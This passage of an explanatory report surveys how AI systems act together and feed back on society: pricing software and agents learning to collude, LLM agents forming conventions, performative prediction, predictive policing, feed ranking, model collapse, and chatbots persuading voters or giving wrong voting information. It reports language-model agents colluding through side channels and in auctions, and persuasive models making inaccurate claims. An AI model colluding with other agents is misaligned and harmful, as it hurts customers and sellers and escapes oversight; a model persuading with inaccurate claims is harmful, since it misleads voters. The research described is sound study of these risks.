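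This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps stations forecast demand or follow their costs, because a single adopter would then benefit too. Margins also did not rise at stations without a local competitor. However, Assad and co-authors had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They also could not observe what the programs had learned. Margins may have risen because the programs punished price cuts, or because both had stopped trying lower prices.

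Evidence from other industries is less specific. According to Fish and colleagues, research by Adams and co-authors (2026) found that the share of pricing jobs related to AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups (the gap between a product's price and the cost of making it) faster than others. Markups can rise because firms respond to one another by competing less, but they can also rise without this, because software identifies customers who will pay more or because successful firms are the first to buy such software.

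### The RealPage case

In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to large landlords. According to the department, competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. A landlord could therefore benefit from rivals' confidential information without speaking to them.

RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and allows RealPage to train its models on competitors' private data only when that data is at least a year old. The company must also remove or redesign features that made it harder for rents to fall, and accept an outside monitor.

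Courts can deal with shared private data more easily than with agents that learn alone, because people arrange the sharing through contracts and data transfers, which a prosecutor can present as evidence and a judge can prohibit. Two agents that independently learn to charge high prices leave no such contracts or transfers. Each firm told its agent to increase profit, which it did, and the firms may not know what strategies their agents follow. A senior Justice Department official warned companies in May 2026 that "the model did it" would not count as compliance, but competition law still generally requires an agreement before there is an offence.

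Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with unequal data as support for the settlement, since prices fell when one agent lost access to the history of its rival's prices. But petrol stations and online shops display their prices to everyone, so banning the exchange of private data would not change much in such markets.

The law may again be able to address collusion when agents can send messages, because messages leave a record. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which language models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

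### Conventions in groups of agents

Agents can settle on more than prices without anyone deciding the outcome. People who interact repeatedly develop conventions, such as which side to pass on or what to call a new product. Ariel Flint Ashery and co-authors showed in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025) that groups of language models do this too.

In each round of one experiment, two agents from a group met at random and each picked a letter from a list. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Whole groups came to use a single letter, even though each agent remembered only its own last few meetings and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

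Even when agents with no history picked either of two letters equally often, there was often one letter that most groups of them ended up using. This can happen if an agent's response to failure depends slightly on which letter it used. Suppose an agent that fails to match with Q switches to M 55% of the time, while an agent that fails with M switches to Q only 45% of the time. Each failed meeting starts with one user of each letter and leaves, on average, 1.1 users of M and 0.9 of Q, so the group tends towards M.

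Testing a single agent's first choice would not reveal this bias, because it appears only when agents react to one another. The bias is harmless when agents are choosing letters, but they could similarly develop shared habits about which customers to trust or what counts as a fair offer. Ashery and co-authors also found that a committed minority that always used another letter could move a whole group to it, though the size required varied greatly between models. Someone who owned enough agents could therefore choose a convention for everyone else. The agents in these experiments gained only by matching, so they had a stronger reason to conform than most buyers and sellers have.

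### Agents that buy and bargain

When agents act for buyers, the harm can fall on sellers instead. Fish and colleagues also ran auctions in which two GPT-4 agents bid for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to about the item's full value. Agents told that lower bids bring higher profits often bid well below that, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. The average was 0.6% for agents told instead that higher bids win more often.

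In 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might search for restaurants that serve particular dishes, contact several of them, and compare their offers before paying. When given a good shortlist of businesses, the best models got close to the optimal result for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew.

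All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. A fast reply gave a business an estimated 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A single customer might hardly notice, because the first offer is often acceptable. But if most customers used such agents, a restaurant would gain more by answering a second sooner than by improving its food, and its competitors would have to answer faster still to keep up.

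## Systems that change the behaviour they learn from

If restaurants compete to answer buying agents first, sales records will show that restaurants that answer quickly win more customers. A developer who trains the next agent on those records may teach it that customers want quick answers. This is a feedback loop, because the new agent learns from behaviour that earlier agents changed.

### Fitting a model to its own effects

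Suppose a bank charges more interest when it expects more of its borrowers to default. Higher interest makes loans harder to repay, so the prediction helps to cause the defaults. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a similar example and call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they predict.

Suppose 10 in every 100 borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and each predicted default adds half a default. The observed number is then 10 plus half the predicted number. If the bank starts by predicting 10, it sees 15 defaults. It refits its model to the new data each time, so it next predicts 15 and sees 17.5, then predicts 17.5 and sees 18.75. The predictions settle at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

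If the observed number equals a plus b times the last prediction, and the model is repeatedly refitted to the latest observation, its predictions settle at a/(1 − b) as long as b is between −1 and 1. The same formula gives the total fall in a market where an initial fall of a causes another b times as large, which causes another in the same proportion, and so on. If a were 10 and b were 1.2, the predictions would run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing until something outside the formula stopped them.

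Perdomo and colleagues write the retraining rule for any model as

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θₜ)

Here θₜ denotes the model's settings in round t, D(θₜ) the data that arise while people use that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) the size of the model's error on case Z under settings θ. In each round, the developer picks the settings with the smallest average error on data that the previous settings helped produce.

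Retraining is certain to settle at a single point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the settings change, γ measures how sharply the error grows as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data or the settings change. People must therefore react weakly enough to the model, compared with how sharply the error grows away from the best settings. For the bank, γ and β are equal under the usual squared error, so its ε of 0.5 is below the required limit of 1.

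When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If a navigation app predicts a jam and all its users avoid the road, the road stays clear. If the app then learns from that day's traffic and predicts a clear road, everyone takes it and causes a jam. The app could alternate between the two predictions forever.

A stable point can be a bad one. When the bank predicts 20 defaults, 20 occur, so an auditor would find its predictions accurate and retraining would change nothing. But twice as many borrowers default as would have if the bank had predicted none. The number 20 depends on how borrowers respond to interest rates, and nobody at the bank chose it.

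A developer could instead look for the model that is most accurate after accounting for its own influence, but this might not help the people it describes either. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, predictions push outcomes further from 50%. Suppose one group would succeed 70% of the time without predictions and another 30%, and each prediction moves a group's success rate away from 50% by a fifth of the prediction's own distance from 50%. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which are correct. The model with the smallest average squared error predicts 83% and 17%, and the actual success rates become about 77% and 23%. Its predictions are exaggerated, but its average error is smaller because outcomes are easier to predict when their chances are further from 50%. A developer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to widen the gap between the groups.

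### Predictive policing

A system can also affect its own data by directing where people look. Police record more crime where they patrol, so a program that sends patrols wherever past records show the most crime may keep sending them to the same places.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball represents one in area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime.

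If both areas have the same crime rate, the system never learns this. When the model starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, so one area could receive 90% of them through early luck alone. If 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B uncover a crime, B eventually receives all the patrols, although a division in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

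This runaway can be very slow. If each area starts with 100 records and we ignore random variation, B gets two-thirds of the patrols only after about 300,000 recorded crimes. Real programs give less weight to old records or drop them, which can make the shift much faster.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas whether or not an officer is there. If reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area B about 54% of the patrols instead of 100%. But when they simulated PredPol, a commercial program, with data from Oakland, California, its predictions remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

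Ensign and colleagues also tested a remedy. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, the program discards nine in ten of the crimes they discover there and only one in ten of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, this made patrols match the distribution of crime again. The remedy may not work if residents report crimes, or police record them, more fully in some areas than in others, as they often do.

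There is little evidence on whether such loops occur in real cities. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small target areas picked by either an algorithm or a police analyst. The algorithm's areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts'. But they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise, and the racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two methods.

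The algorithm learned from burglaries and car thefts that victims had reported, so the extra arrests did not feed back into it. A program that learned from arrests would have counted them as evidence of more crime. The trial also switched between algorithm and analyst from day to day within the same divisions, which made it poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over months. According to the AI Incident Database, the study came from PredPol's founders, and there have been few independent reviews because the companies have not released their raw data.

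Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found signs that predictive policing can lower or raise the recorded crime it learns from, depending on the type of crime. When PredPol changed the list of crimes it used in a large US jurisdiction, some of its target areas moved, so Jabri could compare places that police were given as targets with similar places that had been dropped. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Weaker evidence suggested that they increased recorded traffic incidents, which officers mostly find by looking.

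A program that learns from burglaries may therefore partly correct itself, because patrols that prevent burglaries lower its next prediction, while one that learns from traffic stops may reinforce its own predictions. Jabri also found that the patrols disproportionately affected arrests of Black people, both for serious violence and in traffic incidents. The self-correction depends on patrols preventing crime, which they do not always do. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, rates a predictive policing experiment in Philadelphia "No Effects".

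In simulations of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that feedback concentrated patrols in particular neighbourhoods, though not always the ones critics expect. When the programs used all crime records, most scenarios trended towards more officers in White neighbourhoods, even relative to those neighbourhoods' share of crime. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than patrolling known hotspots, but its biases grew faster in most scenarios.

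### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Arrests are a proxy for crime, a measurable stand-in for something people care about but cannot measure directly. Social media companies need proxies because they cannot see whether a post was worth reading. They can see whether people commented on it, shared it or lingered over it, and an engagement-based feed first shows the posts it predicts will get the most of these reactions.

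In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The head of the feed explained in Mosseri (2018), *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, that the aim was to help people connect with one another and to make the feed less about consuming media in isolation. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and expected people to spend less time on the site.

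Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that Facebook was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017 and by staff fears that users might eventually leave.

Facebook measured its success in points: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It then adjusted the points for how the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, four significant comments counted for more than 100 likes, even if the commenters were insulting one another.

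By some measures the change worked. Comments declined more slowly and users found posts from close connections more meaningful, though time on the site fell, as Facebook had predicted. In surveys that summer, however, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the weight on reshares was making angry voices more prominent. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts spread widely while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly, and that staff felt pressure to produce bad content.

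Political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Some parties that had turned negative worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

If these accounts are right, both parties and users were part of the feedback loop. Parties wrote the kind of posts that Facebook ranked highly, users argued under them, and the system counted those arguments as a reason to keep ranking such posts highly. A party that returned to milder posts while its rivals did not would have lost readers to them. Facebook had chosen the points, but neither it nor the parties had decided that campaigns should become nastier.

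The parties' claims are disputed. An outside analysis for The Washington Post (2021) found that negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But the opposition party Civic Platform seemed to become more negative in 2015, well before the change, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the conflict took place elsewhere.

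Wider data show the incentive for negative posts more clearly than its cause. *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election* examined 8,153 Facebook posts by parties in 12 countries. Negative posts were less common than positive and neutral ones, but users shared them more. All the posts date from 2019, after Facebook's 2018 ranking change, so they cannot show whether the change was responsible. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes research on US parties, which found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019. The researchers thought Facebook's change was a possible cause but could not be sure.

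The parties complained that Facebook's ranking change rewarded attacks. Facebook's spokesman said the change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That may well be true, but it does not answer the parties' complaint. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), the company also rejected the accusation that it ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good.

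Facebook did adopt some fixes. In spring 2020 it stopped favouring civic and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and by October it had cut the weight of the angry emoji from five points to zero. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the first fix if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. By then the company was protecting the score it had introduced to measure users' well-being, even though its staff had warned that the score rewarded anger.

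### Experiments on feeds and political attitudes

More direct evidence comes from experiments that change or compare what individual users see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing in advance which feed each came from.

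The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings usually vary.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

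If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average engagement-based tweet angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The effect on readers' own views was much smaller. It also might not last, because Milli and colleagues measured it straight after each tweet.

Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had selected, which suggests that the anger in their feeds did not simply reflect their taste in whom to follow. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets that users said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility. But it may also have contained more content that agreed with users' existing politics, which would be a drawback of ranking tweets by what users say they want.

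Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether such content changes attitudes over a longer period. They used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved these up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Seeing more also made people sadder and angrier at the time.

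Earlier experiments had found no such effect. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. In related experiments on Facebook, they removed reshared posts or reduced content from politically like-minded sources. Each experiment changed what people saw, but none detectably changed their political polarisation.

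These results don't necessarily contradict Piccardi and colleagues' findings. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political content and posts from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have offset one another. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to matter. Facebook had also taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its standard feed may have been milder than usual.

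Turning off a ranking algorithm may also not undo its effects. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and co-authors found that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions on some issues in a conservative direction, while switching back had no comparable effect. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching back, which carried the algorithm's influence into their chronological feeds.

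All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users while politicians and publishers went on writing for everyone else. Such experiments can measure how a feed affects its readers, but would miss the kind of change the Polish parties described. To detect that, researchers would need to vary the ranking across whole countries or regions and observe what the parties there write.

### When people learn from language models

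Language models can enter a similar loop. People pick up a model's wording and judgements, and the next model is trained on what those people say and write. The loop could work through small habits, such as which arguments come to mind first, as well as through any deliberate persuasion by chatbots.

Model collapse is a different problem that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose a rare word makes up 1% of human text, and a model learns only from a sample of 100 words. The word has a 37% chance of being missing from the sample. If it is missing, the model never learns it, and neither does any later model trained only on this one's output. Real models train on far more text, but they can still lose the rarest words, facts and styles.

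Ilia Shumailov and co-authors demonstrated this in 2024 by training each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping some human text in the training data made the decline much milder. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey, reports a matching theoretical result, that retraining converges if the share of data from earlier models is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) treats collapse as part of the broader question of what repeated retraining converges to.

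Developers can limit model collapse by keeping old text, filtering out machine-written text and paying people to write more. These measures don't stop the feedback loop through people that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe, because a filter will correctly classify text as human-written even if its writer has adopted a chatbot's phrases or opinions.

Some evidence suggests that people do adopt them. Dmitry Kobak and co-authors estimated from sudden changes in vocabulary that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. That figure mostly reflects text that models wrote or edited, so it is weak evidence of how people write unaided. Speech is better evidence, and Hiromu Yakura and co-authors found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in academic talks on YouTube and in podcasts after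 its release. However, some speakers may have been reading from AI-written scripts, and adopting a model's vocabulary does not show that anyone has delegated a decision to it.

In an experiment by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024), people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and chose sad 53% of the time although the sets were balanced. An image classifier trained on their answers chose sad 65% of the time. When other people then worked with the classifier, they became more likely to choose sad.

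The classifier had turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15. If people took on more than a fifth of a model's bias, and each new model magnified their bias fivefold, the bias would grow with every round until something limited it. But the classifier was small and the task ambiguous, which left room for the bias to grow. Glickman and Sharot also did not train another model on the second group's answers.

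Nobody has measured the full loop for language models in ordinary use. That would require measuring how much people's habits change when a model's output changes, and how much the next model's output changes when those habits change. The product of these two numbers plays the same role as b in the bank's formula. If it is below 1, a small change in a model's output is magnified but eventually settles, and if it is above 1, the change keeps growing. The second number is easier to estimate, because a developer can train two models on slightly different text and compare them. Estimating the first requires people whom AI has not influenced, or at least groups who have long used different models, and both become harder to find as more people use the same few products.

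## Chatbots and the choices of voters

People who adopt a chatbot's judgements may also vote according to them. A chatbot can influence an election by recommending a party, by changing someone's mind in conversation, or by misstating the voting rules. These effects add up if the chatbot pushes many voters the same way, and mostly cancel out if it pushes them in different directions.

### How advice adds up

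Suppose 10 million people vote in a race between candidates A and B. Of these, 20% consult a chatbot, and 5% of those vote as it recommends. These 100,000 people would otherwise have split evenly. If the chatbot recommends A to 60% of them and B to 40%, A gets 60,000 of their votes and B gets 40,000. The margin moves toward A by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points.

If the chatbot had instead tossed a coin for each voter, the margin would typically have moved by only about 300 votes, because 100,000 separate coin tosses nearly balance. Many people would have received advice that didn't suit them, but the result would hardly have changed. The 60 to 40 split has a much larger effect because the chatbot has the same lean in every conversation, just as many firms that use one model make correlated errors.

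As a share of all votes, the change in the margin is

2 × c × f × (p − q)

Here c is the share of voters who consult a chatbot, f is the share of those who follow its advice, p is the share of followers it tells to vote for A, and q is the share of followers who would have voted for A without the chatbot.

| Change to the example | Margin moves by |
|---|---|
| None | 20,000 votes |
| 10% of voters consult a chatbot | 10,000 |
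| 20% of those who consult it follow it | 80,000 |
| The advice splits 52 to 48 | 4,000 |
| The followers would have split 60 to 40 anyway | 0 |
| Half the followers use a chatbot that leans equally far towards B | 0 |

Surveys give some idea of c. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In late September 2026, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot in the midterm elections, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for.

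Other surveys give different figures, probably in part because their questions differ. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, in which 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for conversations with friends, family or colleagues. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that in March, 37% of US adults said they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate, so such use has room to grow.

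The value of f is much less certain. Someone who asks a chatbot to help them decide may also read a newspaper and talk to a neighbour, and may already have been leaning towards the candidate it recommends.

### The Dutch test

A week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. It had compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which match users' answers to political questions with the parties' positions. According to Particle News' *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots*, the regulator gave the four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok) simulated voter profiles based on the positions of Dutch parties.

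The regulator's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. The two parties were the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with 30% and 25% of first places respectively, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* notes that opinion polls at the time gave the two a combined vote share of just over a third. The chatbots almost never named some other parties, including the centre-right CDA, even when a profile exactly matched one of those parties' positions.

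The regulator attributed the skew to the way chatbots work and did not accuse anyone of intending it. Its deputy head, Monique Verdier, also objected that this is "unclear and difficult to verify" (*Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog*, The Jakarta Post, 2025). One plausible reason for the skew is that people write far more about the best-known party on each side than about similar parties, so a model that identifies a voter as right-wing or left-wing names that party.

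If so, the errors partly cancel between left and right but add up within each side. If 100,000 Dutch voters had followed such advice instead of voting as the polls predicted, the two favoured parties would have gained about 22,000 votes between them, and parties such as the CDA would have lost them. A seat in the Dutch parliament takes about 70,000 votes, so the gain would have been about a third of a seat. The estimate is rough, because real voters may not resemble the regulator's profiles.

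The election result shows no obvious sign of the chatbots' influence. Both parties they favoured lost seats, and D66, a centrist party that they put first much less often, won the most votes. But D66 beat the PVV by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than 10 million, so a skew of the size in the example would have come close to changing which party came first.

Few Dutch voters planned to use AI for voting advice. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) describes a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. If young people follow chatbots most, a skew in the advice would most help or hurt the parties that compete for young voters.

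### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can also change votes by arguing for one side, without recommending anyone. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured this effect. The first, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers later ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

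Summarising the results in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that the US conversations moved people's preference about 2 to 3 points towards the model's candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Roughly a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. The models mostly won over people who had opposed their candidate, but they also made the candidate's existing supporters say they were slightly more likely to vote.

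Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the opponent. The Canadian and Polish figures come from the standard version of the conversation.

| Election | Candidate | Increase in stated votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US | Harris | 3.1 |
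| US | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The effects may have been smaller in the US because voters there already knew a lot about both candidates. Chatbots could therefore matter most in local races and referendums, where people know less. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

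The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), shows what makes a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. People moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, across versions of the experiment. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

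Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point to the persuasive effect, while instructing the model to focus on facts and evidence raised it from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Persuasion also rose when the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method made a small model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so even a campaign or group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot.

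More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30% of these, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation in the average version. Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect. Accuracy probably fell because models that made a great many claims ran out of true ones.

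A chatbot's persuasiveness can also change without anyone intending to influence voters. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points and an August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were thought to be the same size. The newer version also made considerably more inaccurate claims. OpenAI had changed the later stages of the model's training, presumably to make it a better general assistant, so an ordinary product update may have made the model better at changing political opinions.

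The effect on votes depends largely on who uses such models. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 5% of 10 million voters and raises its candidate's share among them by 2 points. The candidate would gain 10,000 votes if the election were held that day, or about 3,300 if it were held a month later and a third of the effect lasted. If the rival campaign reaches as many people with an equally good chatbot, the effects on the vote roughly cancel, but the voters each chatbot reached will have heard different inaccurate claims.

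In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, even though Lin and colleagues had told them to stick to facts. AI did much of the fact-checking, so bias in its ratings could explain part of the difference, although the researchers validated those ratings.

### Later experiments

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that measured behaviour as well as opinions. Across 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. However, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A shift on an opinion scale is therefore a poor guide to how many votes would change, and could overstate or understate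 the number.

AI seems to persuade at least as well as skilled people do. The first study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was the most persuasive. A campaign can also run thousands of copies of a chatbot to talk to voters, far more than the number of debating champions it could hire.

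*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study also found that tailoring barely helped, but in that study a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The British study was probably large enough to detect differences that a smaller one would miss.

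None of these experiments measured votes in an actual election. People can sign a petition in a minute at the end of a conversation, whereas a voter may hear many other arguments before voting.

### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can keep people from voting without changing their opinions. In Labow's poll, 12% of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, and 10% to find out how to register.

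*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest test of AI answers to voters' questions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close US races from seven AI services, using questions that people commonly type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting procedures contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

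Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about voting a third of the time, Copilot a quarter of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the test. Gardner, the nonprofit's founder, called for quality controls and argued that AI systems should not provide simple facts if they cannot get them right.

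Other tests found similar problems. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a September study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, a broader category than wrong answers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots that used addresses in every US county. In more than 3,000 voter guides, the chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

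The chatbots often took their mistakes from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. This makes different chatbots more likely to repeat the same error.

Suppose 12% of 10 million would-be voters ask a chatbot how to vote, 5.9% of them get a misleading answer, and one in ten of those misled fails to vote as a result. About 7,100 people then lose their votes, which harms them whether or not it affects the result. If they would have split evenly between the candidates, the margin stays the same. If they would have split 60 to 40, it moves by about 1,400 votes.

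Such errors can affect some voters more than others. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions asked in English. If Spanish speakers vote differently from their neighbours, this gap can shift a result even if no chatbot favours a candidate. A wrong deadline for one state can affect everyone there who asks but no one elsewhere.

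### Political slant and the problem of neutrality

The simplest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire designed for people. David Rozado (2024) gave 11 such tests to 24 chat models and found that most scored left of centre. But Paul Röttger and co-authors (2024) showed that models give different answers when they can respond freely, as they do in most conversations with users, than when they have to pick from a list.

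Researchers can also ask people to judge the answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate responses from 24 models to political questions. The raters, Democrats as well as Republicans, saw most models as left-leaning. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. This method measures how answers come across to users, but an accurate answer can seem slanted to people who have the facts wrong.

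Developers also have their own tests. In 2025 Anthropic published one that gives a model paired requests, such as essays for and against a policy, and compares how well it handles each. This detects a model that argues well for one side but makes excuses when asked to argue for the other. It is a poor guide to which party the model would recommend, and the Dutch chatbots were skewed towards both a party on the left and one on the right.

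People also disagree about what a neutral adviser would do. In a parliament of 15 parties, it could recommend each party equally often, or about 7% of the time. It could recommend parties in proportion to their support in the polls, which helps parties that are already large. Or it could recommend the party that best matches each user, but that requires a rule for what counts as a match. Suppose a voter agrees with one party on eight issues out of ten and with another on only six, but those six include the two issues the voter cares about most. Either recommendation is defensible, and an adviser that always settles such cases the same way will shift votes.

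Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, make a similar point about attempts to summarise what a whole population wants. Polls, algorithms and language models all rely on assumptions about what makes a summary representative. No true collective will exists independently of any procedure, so the summaries cannot be checked against one. They conclude that people should use such summaries to reflect on their views, not as binding decisions.

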